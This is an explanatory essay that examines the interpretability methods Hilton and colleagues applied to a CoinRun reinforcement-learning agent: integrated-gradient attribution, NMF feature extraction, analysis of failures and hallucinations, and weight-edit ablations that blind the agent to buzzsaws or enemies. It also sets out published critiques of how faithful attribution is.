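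Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, argue that methods based on plain gradients have no clear baseline and make large errors. They accept attribution from any layer, but they want the baseline to be an all-zero input, which is a black image. A black image still produces some activity in the hidden layers, so the path would start from a different place than it does for Hilton's team, who set every activation in layer 2b to zero. A black image also isn't neutral in CoinRun, because black velocity squares signal movement. But probably no image would make every activation in layer 2b zero, so the team's baseline is also a state that never occurs in play.

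*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proposes a more targeted baseline, a counterfactual version of the input that lacks only the features responsible for the output. Integrated gradients multiplies each gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline, so only features that differ between the two receive attribution. A game is well suited to this method because the program can draw the same frame without its coin. However, the researcher has to choose in advance which object to test, while the zero baseline covers every object at once.

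The attribution also depends on the path. If, in the invented example, the coin's activation rises first and the enemy's second, the coin gets +0.2 and the enemy −0.2. In the opposite order, the enemy changes nothing because there is no coin yet, and the coin then changes nothing because the enemy cancels it, so both get 0. Both results add up to the correct total, as do the +0.1 and −0.1 from the straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that, among methods that follow a single path, only the straight line always gives equal shares to two inputs that have equal values and play interchangeable roles in the function. Economists use the same rule, which they call Aumann–Shapley, to divide the cost of a shared project. The straight line is a fair convention, but the +0.1 and −0.1 depend on choosing it.

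### From activations to objects

Each frame has 32,768 shares, too many for a person to inspect usefully. Hilton's team again used NMF to reduce them, this time on a table of attributions instead of activations.

NMF can't handle negative numbers, and attributions are often negative. The team therefore split each row into two, one with the positive values and one with the sizes of the negative values, and filled the remaining entries with zeros. For example, (0.03, −0.02, 0) becomes (0.03, 0, 0) and (0, 0.02, 0). This doubles the number of rows but keeps the same 32 columns, so a feature consists of the same channels whether it raises or lowers the estimate of success in a particular frame. If the team had instead put the two halves side by side, in 64 columns, the positive and negative attributions from a single channel might have ended up in different features.

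Applying NMF to attributions instead of activations changes which features it finds, because a channel that responds strongly to scenery may hardly affect the value. Suppose a wall channel has an activation of 5 and an average gradient of 0.0001, while a coin channel has an activation of 2 and an average gradient of 0.02. The wall channel would have the larger entry in a table of activations, but its attribution is only 0.0005, compared with 0.04 for the coin channel.

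When the team reduced the attributions to four features, these corresponded to buzzsaw obstacles, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or an enemy moving right. The list is similar to what a human player would name first.

As with the activations, most of the directions were close to single channels, so NMF in effect selected the few channels out of 32 that matter most to the value. Hilton's team report this but don't explain it. It may be partly because the network sets negative results to zero separately in each channel, which can make it useful to keep different objects in different channels. The attributions probably also contribute. If one channel has nearly all the attribution at most positions, most rows of the table look like (0, 0.04, 0), and the patterns that best reproduce them will too.

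Hilton's team built an interactive display from these features. It shows a game frame beside separate overlays for positive and negative attribution. Each feature has its own colour, and a legend shows example patches of what it responds to. Pointing at a legend entry isolates that feature. The full version follows a whole episode, with video controls, a timeline of compressed frames, the network's outputs and the action the agent sampled at each step. If the value suddenly drops, a viewer can pause there, see which colour has grown in the negative overlay, and use the legend to find what that feature detects. The team used the display to trace several of the agent's failures. The same calculation works for the score of any action, but most of their published analysis concerns the value function.

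### Sparse, unexpected and extreme attributions

In one frame that Hilton's team examined, four features at 1,024 positions gave 4,096 position-feature pairs, and ten of those pairs held more than 80% of the total attribution, ignoring signs. The team suggest that the agent's pixel shortcuts explain this. Such tiny points are hard to compare by eye, so the full display spreads each one over its neighbours. The area of a coloured blob then shows how strong the attribution is, but shows less precisely where it comes from.

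Attribution was usually positive for coins and negative for enemies, as one would expect, but not always. In the same frame, the buzzsaw feature had positive attribution at one position and negative attribution right next to it. It is hard to see why part of a buzzsaw would raise the agent's estimate of success. The team's best guess is collinearity, meaning that two quantities rise and fall together so reliably that training can't separate their effects.

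"Understanding RL Vision" illustrates this with the coin and the long wall that appear at the end of every level. Suppose the value should rise by 2% when the end comes into view. A network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Because the two objects appear together in ordinary levels, both networks give nearly the same value, and training does little to favor either.

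Attribution would describe both networks correctly. In the second, the wall does lower the value, but it would be wrong to conclude that the agent regards walls as dangerous. Something similar could explain the buzzsaw. If a buzzsaw nearly always activates two neighbouring positions, later layers can add a little for one and subtract more for the other. This is a guess that the team didn't test.

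If a coin appeared without a wall, the value would rise by 1% in one of the two imaginary networks and by 3% in the other. A third network that added 0% for the coin and 2% for the wall would also fit the values seen in ordinary levels. Which of these networks the real agent resembles is important for the later experiment in which researchers moved the coin.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of features can at once be faithful to each trained model, stay the same when the model is retrained, and put every pair of features in order. Suppose training can produce one agent that relies more on coins and another that relies more on walls. A ranking that stays the same for both has to put one object first, so it will be wrong about one of the agents. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places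 in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. These models were ensembles of decision trees, so the figure doesn't carry over to CoinRun, but the proof doesn't depend on the type of model.

Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the attributions of 25 or more retrained models and reporting a tie where the features are interchangeable. In the breast cancer pair, the two features still swapped ranks about 30% of the time when attributions were averaged over 25 models. Even a perfect average would only show what CoinRun agents tend to rely on. Hilton's team wanted to know how this particular agent works, which requires its own attributions.

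*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) recommends giving credit to groups of correlated features instead of to each feature. In the coin-and-wall example, the pair gets +2% in both networks, which is stable and correct but doesn't show whether the agent's estimate depends on the coin.

Attribution was strangest in frames where an unusual event made the network output extreme values. In one such frame, most features had large amounts of both positive and negative attribution. Hilton's team say they have no good explanation for the mixed signs, though features may interact in more complicated ways than usual in these frames. Often a considerable part of the attribution also fitted none of the NMF features, and the display shows this part as a separate "residual". The residual is easier to explain, because NMF gives every frame the same weight, so a few unusual frames have little influence on which features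 it finds.

### Blurring the image instead

A more direct way to measure importance is to change the image and see what happens. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, did this with agents that, like the CoinRun agent, have both a policy and a value function. They blurred a small region of the screen, ran the network again, and calculated a score for that region:

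S = ½ (V(original) − V(blurred))²

For the policy, the blurring method measures the squared changes in the scores of all the actions. It blurs the region because covering it with a grey square would add new edges and colours, which could themselves affect the network. Repeating this for patches 5 pixels apart takes about 256 extra runs for an 80 by 80 image, while the CoinRun method needs ten gradient calculations.

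Squaring the difference removes its sign, so a coin that raises the value by 5% and a buzzsaw that lowers it by 5% get the same score. These maps therefore show where the important objects are, but not what kind of object the network has detected or whether it raises or lowers the value. Integrated gradients with NMF shows both the kind of object and the direction of its effect, though only if the features are labeled correctly.

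Blurring has the advantage of measuring the effect of an actual change. In the invented example, removing the enemy would raise the value from 0.5 to 0.7, and removing the coin would leave it at 0.5. The enemy's presence therefore has an effect of −0.2 and the coin's has an effect of 0, the same shares that gradient times activation gave. They match because this F changes linearly with each activation when the other is held fixed. In a real network they usually wouldn't match. The shares in this example don't correctly divide up the total, but they do correctly describe what would happen if one object disappeared.

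Greydanus and colleagues also tested their maps on agents with a known flaw. They added "hint pixels" to the screen that showed the move an expert agent would make, and trained some agents with these hints and others with random ones. The two kinds of agent looked alike in play, but the maps clearly showed the first kind attending to the hints. The researchers then showed videos of two Breakout agents to 31 students. Without the maps, 48% thought the agent that relied on hints had the more robust strategy, and 35% chose the other agent. With the maps, 26% chose the agent that relied on hints, and 58% chose the other.

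They also found that the regions that mattered most to the policy were generally very different from those that mattered to the value function, so an object that the CoinRun display shows raising or lowering the value estimate may have little influence on the agent's actions.

### How far attribution can be trusted

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), the most relevant recent test, examined attributions to features inside a network, as Hilton's team did, but in a language model. It compared the attributions of 116 features with the effects of changing those features directly. The size of an attribution was a modest guide to the size of the effect, with correlations of about 0.26 to 0.28 for integrated gradients. For the direction of the effect, the correlation was near zero. If CoinRun were similar, "good news" and "bad news" would be the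 least reliable part of the display. The signs that Hilton's team saw mostly made sense, which is some evidence that CoinRun is different, but the team judged them by looking at frames, not by running a test of this kind.

*WOMBAT* (2026) tested integrated gradients on networks with known mechanisms, which respond to particular patterns of atoms in a molecule. In some cases the method gave credit to atoms outside the pattern. This happened because the gradient spiked partway along the path, where a tiny change to an irrelevant atom passed from one activation to the next until it reached the output. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along the whole path, including those at points that never occur in real use. The path from zero in CoinRun has the same weakness.

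Attributions for a trained game-playing agent can't be checked against an independent account of its mechanism, because nobody has one. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) build a system where every step is known, a copy of the Atari console through which gradients can flow. It exactly reproduces the memory and screen of a reference emulator on 64 games. So far they have shown that gradients can trace the path from the joystick to the screen. Failure on this console would be a reason to doubt an attribution method, but a method that succeeds could still fail on the CoinRun agent, because a console isn't a trained network.

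*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) points out that the results of attribution tests can depend on the size of the altered region, what replaces it, and which output the experimenter measures. Sundararajan and colleagues had the same difficulty in 2017. When a test went badly, they couldn't tell whether the cause was the unnatural test images, the network or the attribution method. They argued from axioms instead, which avoids the problem but can't show that the axioms are the right ones.

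Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the median correlation between two rankings for the same prediction was below 0.5. They propose a checklist of ten things to report so that readers can see what an attribution depends on. Hilton's team stated their baseline, path and number of steps, so readers can criticise those choices.

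I think the most serious objection comes from Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, because it applies to completeness, the property that makes integrated gradients attractive. They proved that, for reasonably complex networks, methods that satisfy completeness and a second condition called linearity can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output responds to a change in a feature. The shares have to account for the whole change in output between the baseline and the actual input, which can reveal very little about how the output changes near that input.

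In the invented example, if the enemy's activation rises from 2 to 3, integrated gradients gives the coin +0.05 and the enemy −0.15. The coin's attribution is still positive, but its gradient is now 0.2 − 0.3, or −0.1, so a stronger response to the coin would lower the value. The theorem concerns what a user can guarantee without further assumptions, and attributions may do better on a particular network. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. In CoinRun, that could mean varying the coin's activation and recording the value.

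Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) had reached a similar conclusion about games in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They collected 46 claims that researchers had made about agents based on saliency maps, and found that only 3 came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. They then tested some claims by changing the game. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the maps suggested that the agent was paying attention to the displayed score. When they altered the displayed score, the agent played worse, by amounts that depended on the alteration, but the maps stayed much the same. In another test, they moved enemies closer to the player, and the enemies hardly became more salient, although the maps had suggested they would.

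Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are good for generating hypotheses but can't confirm them. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the maps to measure systematically how an agent's attention shifts during training, instead of interpreting single frames. This makes the observations less subjective but doesn't replace an experiment. Hilton's team ran an experiment on their own agent by removing features they had identified through attribution and counting how often the agent then died.

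## What did the method reveal about the agent's mistakes?

Before editing the network, Hilton's team used their display to investigate the agent's mistakes. They looked at levels where the agent died, and at single frames where the value function was badly wrong even though the agent kept playing normally.

### Three failed levels

Hilton's team examined a few of the agent's failures and report that they could usually work out what had happened. They published step-by-step analyses of three, showing the attributions, the value estimate and the chosen action at each step.

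In one level, a moving enemy hides a buzzsaw while the character is in mid-air. The agent steers too far to the right, and by the time the buzzsaw reappears, it is too late to avoid it. A human player would have remembered the buzzsaw, but the agent chooses each action from the current image alone. Steering also has less effect in mid-air, so a late correction achieves little.

The lack of memory caused a similar problem in another level, where the agent jumped towards a platform. Because the image stays centred on the character, the platform slid below the bottom edge during the jump. With its landing place out of view, the agent didn't move far enough to the right.

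In the remaining level, the agent presses "down" while the character is standing on a box, which Hilton's team interpret as an attempt to delay a jump. But pressing "down" on a box also makes the character step off, and here it steps onto an enemy. Lack of memory is a less obvious cause of this mistake. The game draws a character that is about to jump differently from one in mid-air, so the agent could probably see that a jump was pending.

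Bad luck may be a better explanation, because the agent picks its actions at random according to the policy's probabilities. Hilton's team found that an unlucky pick was often partly responsible for a failure. Suppose the policy gives harmful actions a total probability of 1% at every step. In a 100-step level, the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Most of these actions won't matter, because the agent can correct them on the next step, but it may not have time if the character is in mid-air or next to an enemy.

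Luck also affects how we should interpret the "down" press. If the policy gave "down" a high probability, the agent may well have learned to delay jumps this way, and the box made this useful habit fatal. If the probability was only 1%, the agent may not have been trying to delay a jump at all.

### Searching for errors in the value function

The value function can make errors even in levels that the agent completes, and these are harder to find than failed levels. To find them, Hilton's team searched for steps with an unusually high or low advantage, which the training algorithm uses to measure how much better or worse an action turned out than the agent predicted. The formula for advantage is called generalized advantage estimation (GAE), and Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) analysed it in detail in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. Hilton's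 team kept the training settings of 0.999 for the discount factor, γ, and 0.95 for λ, so each one-step error in the GAE sum has about 0.949 times the weight of the one before.

Suppose the value drops from 0.94 to 0.85 for one frame and then returns to 0.94. The agent receives no reward during these steps, and for simplicity we treat all later errors as zero.

| Frame | Value | One-step error, δ | Advantage, Â |
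|---|---|---|---|
| Before the dip | 0.94 | 0.999 × 0.85 − 0.94 ≈ −0.091 | −0.091 + 0.949 × 0.089 ≈ −0.006 |
| The dip | 0.85 | 0.999 × 0.94 − 0.85 ≈ +0.089 | +0.089 |

The one-step errors make it look as if the agent took a terrible action and then an excellent one. In the GAE column, the two errors nearly cancel for the frame before the dip, so only the dipped frame stands out. A brief rise in value produces an advantage of the opposite sign. If the value goes from 0.95 to 0.98 and back, the advantage is about −0.031 in the high frame and almost zero in the frame before.

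The setting of λ determines how well this works. With λ at 0, GAE is just the one-step error, and both frames would stand out. With λ at 1, GAE compares the value with all the discounted reward that followed, so a death would count heavily against every earlier frame in the level. At 0.95, a death when the value is 0.9 contributes about −0.53 to the advantage ten steps earlier, but only −0.07 fifty steps earlier. Even so, deaths produce advantages of much larger magnitude than a one-frame dip does, so a search for the most extreme advantages would find many deaths before a dip.

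An extreme advantage can come from an error in the value function rather than from an unusually good or bad action. Schulman and colleagues show that the one-step error equals the action's true advantage on average if the value function is exact. The value function is not exact in the dipped frame, where almost any action would have looked good because the value was about to recover anyway. A person still has to look at the frame to find out whether something unexpected happened in the game or the value function's forecast was wrong.

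### Two hallucinations

The search found two frames in which the network seemed to detect an object that wasn't there, an error Hilton's team call a hallucination. In one, the value rose from 95% to 98% for a single step. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to be next to a wall, and the network apparently mistook it for a coin. In the other, the value fell from 94% to 85% for a single step. The character was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, and the network apparently mistook the character for a buzzsaw.

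Both errors fit the team's suggestion that the network recognises objects by small arrangements of pixels. The background shifts as the character moves, so a chance resemblance to an object can easily disappear in the next frame. The wall may also have contributed to the false coin, since real coins appear near a long wall at the end of the level.

Neither hallucination changed the agent's behaviour. The policy shares the value function's object detectors, so a false buzzsaw could have made the agent dodge, but Hilton's team think the errors were too brief for that. A similar error during training could do slight harm, because the false advantage of +0.089 would make the action the agent had just taken a little more likely.

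The buzzsaw explanation is the less certain of the two. The frame also contained a real buzzsaw, and Hilton's team blamed the character because the display drew a larger circle around the character than around the buzzsaw. But the team was relying on attribution in the frame where it gave odd results, with most features having attributions of both signs.

The character also appears in beige, blue and green, so redrawing the same frame with a beige character could test this explanation. If the explanation is right, the value should return to about 94%. If the value stayed near 85% and recovered only when the real buzzsaw disappeared, the explanation would be wrong.

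### How much do these cases prove?

Hilton's team describe the three failures as cherry-picked. They don't say how many failures they examined or how many they could explain, so their word "usually" is the only estimate of their success rate. Three cases would be too few to estimate it even if the team had picked them at random and explained them all correctly, because with a true success rate of 37% they would still explain all three about 5% of the time. If they had explained all 73 failures from their separate run of 10,000 levels, the same calculation would put the rate at about 96% or higher.

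The problem is common in interpretability research. *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (2026) argues that one to five successful examples give no information about the typical quality of a method's explanations. It recommends measuring quality on every test case and stating how the researchers chose any examples they show.

Hilton's team also came up with their explanations after the deaths had happened. A researcher who knows that the character hit a buzzsaw will look for a mistake involving the buzzsaw, and most episodes contain something that could plausibly explain the death. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites the failures and hallucinations in CoinRun as an example of researchers validating their methods. That seems generous, because the same review proposes judging an explanation by how well it predicts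 the network's behaviour, and Hilton's team were explaining behaviour they had already seen.

Explanations of this kind have failed when researchers tested them. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, and a popular theory was that agents learn to aim for a tunnel through the wall of bricks. Saliency maps seemed to support this theory because the tunnel lit up. Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks and the tunnel sideways, and found that the tunnel became less salient when it was on the left and more salient when it was on the right. The map depended heavily on the tunnel's position, so it was poor evidence that the agent had learned to recognise tunnels in general.

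Atrey and colleagues also criticise a claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, because it is unclear what observation could prove it false. The claim that "the network mistook the character for a buzzsaw" has the same problem unless someone adds a prediction, such as how the value estimate will change when the character changes colour.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, distinguish between diagnosing known failures and anticipating new ones. Hilton's team diagnosed known failures here, but their explanation of the hidden buzzsaw could also be used to make predictions. If it is right, the agent should die more often in levels where enemies patrol in front of buzzsaws, and an agent that sees several recent frames should rarely die this way. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) calls for predictions of this kind, including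 which changes would prevent a failure.

The team's feeling that they understood a failure is also weak evidence that they did. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained Ms. Pacman agents to pursue four different goals, such as eating dots or losing a life as fast as possible, then asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from one of four kinds of explanation. People were right 53.0% of the time with videos of similar moments from the agent's training, but only 22.5% of the time with saliency maps, compared with 25% for guessing. Their accuracy did not correlate with how well they felt they understood an explanation. Hilton's team had far more expertise and could follow whole episodes, so they probably did much better, but the study is a good reason to measure accuracy separately from confidence.

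### Testing the explanations properly

CoinRun suits systematic tests because researchers can replay a level and change one thing at a time. For the hidden buzzsaw, they could replay the level 100 times from the moment the enemy covers it, with new randomness each time. If the agent dies in 3 of the 100 replays, the original death was mostly bad luck. If it dies in 90, they could repeat the experiment with the buzzsaw drawn in front of the enemy. A large fall in deaths would show that hiding the buzzsaw was the cause. Moving the enemy away would be a worse test because the enemy is also a hazard.

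We know from the network's design that it has no memory, but this doesn't prove that a lack of memory caused a particular death, because agents can sometimes compensate. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) describes an agent without internal memory that used its own position to keep track of an earlier cue. The experimenters could not tell from ordinary play whether an agent relied on internal memory, so they had to change its surroundings partway through an episode.

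To estimate how often the method works, researchers would need to apply it to every failure in a run, or to a random sample of them. For each failure, they should write down a change they think would have saved the agent, then test it in the game. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, recommend a similar measure, in which people identify what must change for the agent to act differently.

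The test would also need a comparison group that sees only ordinary video of the same failures. A viewer could plausibly notice an enemy passing in front of a buzzsaw without attribution, so a correct explanation doesn't by itself show that the display helped. The hallucinations are better evidence for the display, because the agent's play looked normal and video would not have shown them.

Another option is to give people an agent with a fault that the experimenters introduced. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) did this with two Space Invaders agents that scored about equally, one of which couldn't see its own ship. Sixty people tried to pick out the faulty agent, first from video alone and then after seeing explanations. For 30 people, the explanations were altered game images in which the agent would have acted differently.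 The other 30 saw real frames from other moments, in which it had acted differently. A fixed rule chose the frames, so the experimenters couldn't favour the clearest ones. With the altered images, correct answers rose from 57% to 90%, according to Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*. The group that saw real frames also improved significantly.

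Rachum and colleagues propose a stricter test, which they have not yet run. An AI coding agent receives a faulty game-playing agent and one explanation method, and tries to repair the fault. The score is the share of the lost performance that it recovers:

score = (repaired − faulty) / (healthy − faulty)

If the healthy agent completes 99% of levels, the faulty one 87% and the repaired one 96%, the repair recovers 9 of the 12 percentage points lost, for a score of 0.75. A coding agent working without any explanation method might reach 93%, for a score of 0.5, so the method would get credit only for the extra 0.25. Another coding agent, which is told what the fault is, provides a rough upper limit. The researchers plan at least six runs for each combination of fault and method.

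They expect some methods to make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause of the problem. The hallucinations could easily mislead someone in this way. They are real errors, but neither one affected the agent's play, so a researcher who eliminated them to reduce its death rate might achieve nothing. The agents that Hilton's team deliberately blinded to buzzsaws or to enemies moving left would be good for testing this, because their main fault is already known.

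## Did removing a feature make the agent blind to the object?

Removing the buzzsaw feature made the agent die on buzzsaws about 34 times as often, but didn't make it completely blind to them. Hilton's team removed the feature by editing the network's weights, using a method Nick Cammarata developed. The edited agents played the ordinary game with unaltered images. The team altered the images for only one comparison, making buzzsaws invisible to the original agent to see how total blindness would affect it.

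This test could have proved the team wrong, unlike the explanations of individual deaths. If the feature had little to do with buzzsaws, or if the agent ignored it when choosing actions, removing it shouldn't have made the character run into more buzzsaws.

### Removing a direction from the weights

Let v be a feature's direction, its list of 32 channel weights, and let a be the layer's 32 activations at one position in the image. The edit subtracts the part of a that lies along v and keeps the rest:

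a′ = a − (v·a / |v|²) v

Here v·a is the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and |v|² is the sum of the squares of v's entries. The same operation written as a matrix is a′ = Pa, where

P = I − vvᵀ / |v|²

Here, I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged, and vvᵀ is a 32 by 32 matrix whose entry in row i and column j is vᵢ times vⱼ. P turns v into zero and doesn't change any list whose dot product with v is zero.

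For example, take a layer with only two channels, where v = (0.9, 0.1) and a = (2, 1):

1. The dot product v·a is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9.
2. The squared length |v|² is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82.
3. Their ratio is 1.9 / 0.82, or about 2.317.
4. Subtracting 2.317 × (0.9, 0.1) from (2, 1) leaves about (−0.09, 0.77).

The edit removes almost all of the first channel's activation and leaves about three quarters of the second's. If v were (0.99, 0.01), the result would be about (−0.01, 0.98). If v were exactly (1, 0), the result would be (0, 1), which is the same as deleting the first channel. The real directions were close to single channels, so each edit was nearly the same as deleting one of the layer's 32 channels.

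The team built this step into the weights of the next convolutional layer, 3a. At each of the 25 positions in that layer's 5 × 5 filters, a 32 by 32 matrix, K, converts incoming activations into contributions to the output channels. The team replaced every K with PK. The contribution from a position is aᵀK, and because P is symmetric,

(Pa)ᵀK = aᵀ(PK)

The new weights therefore produce the same output from the original activations as the old weights would from the projected ones. Deleting a single channel would set 25 × 32 = 800 weights to zero, about 0.2% of the network's total.

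A pooling layer comes between 2b and 3a, so the edit projects the pooled activations. Pooling handles each channel separately, so projecting before or after pooling gives the same result when v is a single channel. The network has no connections that bypass 3a, so the edit keeps the feature from reaching any later layer, including the policy and value function outputs.

Deleting a channel fixes its activation at zero, and other values could have different effects. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that fixing channels in image classifiers at zero did significantly less damage than fixing them at their average activation. Zero is a sensible choice for a buzzsaw detector because the detector should output roughly zero wherever there is no buzzsaw. The later layers then receive much the same signal from this channel as they would in a level without buzzsaws.

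### How the edited agents died

Hilton's team ran each agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it hit when it failed. Any collision is fatal, so damage from one hazard can't contribute to a later death from another. The totals in the last column are sums of the published figures.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Multiple or other | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
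| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.73% |
| Buzzsaw edit | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% | 13.05% |
| Left-moving enemy edit | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% | 6.09% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 32.35% |

After the buzzsaw edit, buzzsaw deaths rose from 37 to 1,276, while deaths from left-moving enemies stayed at 16. After the enemy edit, deaths from left-moving enemies rose from 16 to 469, while buzzsaw deaths fell from 37 to 36.

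This kind of experiment, in which researchers remove part of a network and measure what changes, is called an ablation. It needs a control, because removing almost anything might make a network work less well. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of language models, also removes a direction that had failed an earlier validation test, to check that the procedure isn't causing general disturbance. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) uses randomly chosen channels for a similar purpose. Hilton's team don't report an edit to a random channel, but their two edits work fairly well as controls for each other, because general damage would have raised both kinds of death in both agents.

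The extra deaths after the edits also show that the policy relies on these features too, which attribution to the value function had not established.

### Did the edits have side effects?

Hilton's team say the edits had no statistically measurable effects on the agent's other abilities. The figures for the buzzsaw edit support this. But after the enemy edit, deaths from enemies moving right rose from 12 to 97. Two counts of this size would typically differ by about 10 by chance, and these differ by 85.

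The team note that moving enemies can change direction. The agent might fail to see an enemy moving left that then turns round just before the collision, so the death is counted under enemies moving right. For this to explain the whole increase, about one in six of the extra enemy deaths (85 out of 538) would have to involve such a turn. That is plausible, but the team don't report checking it.

The removed channel might instead help the agent detect enemies moving in either direction, not only to the left. Replaying the 97 deaths and noting which way each enemy had been moving over the previous few frames would help settle this. Until someone does that, we can say that the edit was specific to enemies, but not that it was specific to those moving left.

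Small side effects would also be hard to detect, because the original agent so rarely dies. A rise from 16 deaths to 24 would be a 50% increase, yet chance could easily produce it. When the team made buzzsaws invisible, deaths from all other causes fell from 36 to 15, presumably because many characters died on buzzsaws before they reached the other hazards. This could hide some other harm from the edit. The table counts only failures, so it wouldn't show whether an edited agent took longer to reach the coin.

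### Why wasn't the agent completely blind?

A death rate of 12.76% doesn't mean that the edited agent noticed the buzzsaws in all the other levels. Some levels may have no buzzsaw in the character's path, and an agent can jump over one by luck. Even with invisible buzzsaws, the original agent completed about 68% of levels. The invisible-buzzsaw run therefore gives a better yardstick than 100%. After subtracting the original agent's buzzsaw deaths from both figures, the edit achieved

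(12.76 − 0.37) / (32.20 − 0.37) ≈ 0.39

or about 39% of full blindness. Hilton's team briefly tried repeating the edit, and reached around 50% before the agent's other abilities suffered. They don't report a run with invisible enemies, so we can't tell how close the enemy edit came to full blindness.

The 39% is a ratio of deaths, so it doesn't show how many buzzsaws the edited agent detected. The agent might miss some buzzsaws, or it might detect nearly all of them but respond too late. In either case, it has ways of detecting buzzsaws other than the removed feature, as the team concluded.

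The agent may also detect buzzsaws through the feature the team had labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". If it uses that feature for both, this could also explain why repeated edits did harm, because an agent that detects platforms less reliably will misjudge its jumps. This is only a guess, as the team didn't identify the other ways the agent detects buzzsaws.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows how a network can lose one direction and still keep the information about whether an object is present. Suppose a buzzsaw sets two channels to (1, 1), and its absence leaves them at (0, 0). Deleting the first channel turns these into (0, 1) and (0, 0), so a later layer can still tell them apart if it uses the second channel, but not if it uses only the first.

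To test this on networks that process sequences, Jiang trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read some quantity from a layer's activations, removed the direction that the probe used, and trained a new probe. The new one was about as accurate as the old one (0.988 against 0.987 in one network). Jiang then kept removing directions until no such probe could beat chance. In two larger pretrained networks, this reduced relative accuracy on the task by 71% and 89%, compared with less than 3% for removing the same number of random directions.

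The repeated edits in CoinRun were a rough version of this procedure. In a fuller version, the experimenter would train a probe to detect buzzsaws from the 31 remaining channels and count how many directions they must remove before the probe fails. Removing the same number of random directions instead would show whether the harm to other abilities came from losing buzzsaw information or from losing that much of the layer.

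A later part of the network might also offset the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers removed some of a language model's attention heads, which pass information between words, other heads became more important. This can look like self-repair, though the network has learned nothing new since the removal.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the parts which seem to step in were already responding to the missing signal. They studied language models that judge statements true or false, and varied the strength of a signal, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed). Within that range, a later component's contribution to the correct answer roughly followed a straight line:

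E = own + γλ

Suppose "own" is 1 and γ is −3. In normal use, the component contributes −2, which works against the correct answer. When the signal disappears, it contributes +1, so it appears to compensate for the loss even though its rule hasn't changed. Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, as in this example.

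Such counterweights make an ablation understate how much the removed part normally does. The CoinRun network may contain some, but a second route for buzzsaw information seems the simpler explanation, because two of the sixteen labels mention buzzsaws.

Partial effects are common in language models too. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), removing a feature tied to one name weakened the model's preference for that name where it was the correct answer, and had essentially no effect elsewhere. Removing 15 such features together lowered accuracy only from 100% to 98.4%. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour it was known to affect. By comparison, removing roughly one channel from the CoinRun agent had a large effect, a 34-fold rise in deaths, probably in part because the agent's object detectors are concentrated in one layer.

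### What does an ablation prove?

The edits show that the agent uses these features to avoid hazards in ordinary levels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats ablating a feature as evidence that the feature is necessary under the tested conditions. It treats steering, which adds a feature's direction to the activations, as evidence that the feature can be sufficient. The agent needs the buzzsaw feature to keep its original low death rate, but can still avoid some buzzsaws without it.

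To test whether the buzzsaw direction is sufficient to make the character jump, an experimenter could add it to the activations at an empty spot on the floor. Later researchers steered a maze agent through its activations in a similar way. The CoinRun agent once seemed to hallucinate a buzzsaw without any intervention, but the episode was too brief to be a fair test.

An ablation doesn't prove that a feature's label is right. An enemy moving left has a white trail to its right. If the feature detected only these trails, removing it could cause the same deaths as removing a true enemy detector. The team could distinguish these cases by showing the original agent enemies without trails. If it ran into them about as often as the edited agent runs into enemies, "trail" would be the better label.

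Labels can also be incomplete. A hazard feature might have a second use, just as the coin feature is also used to read the character's speed. Removing the hazard feature would eliminate both uses, but the table would reflect the loss of the second only if it caused deaths.

Counting deaths also works only for hazards. Hilton's team report edits for buzzsaws and left-moving enemies but none for coins. In an ordinary level, an agent that keeps running right will eventually touch the coin whether or not the network detects it, so an edit that blinded the agent to coins might hardly change its success rate.

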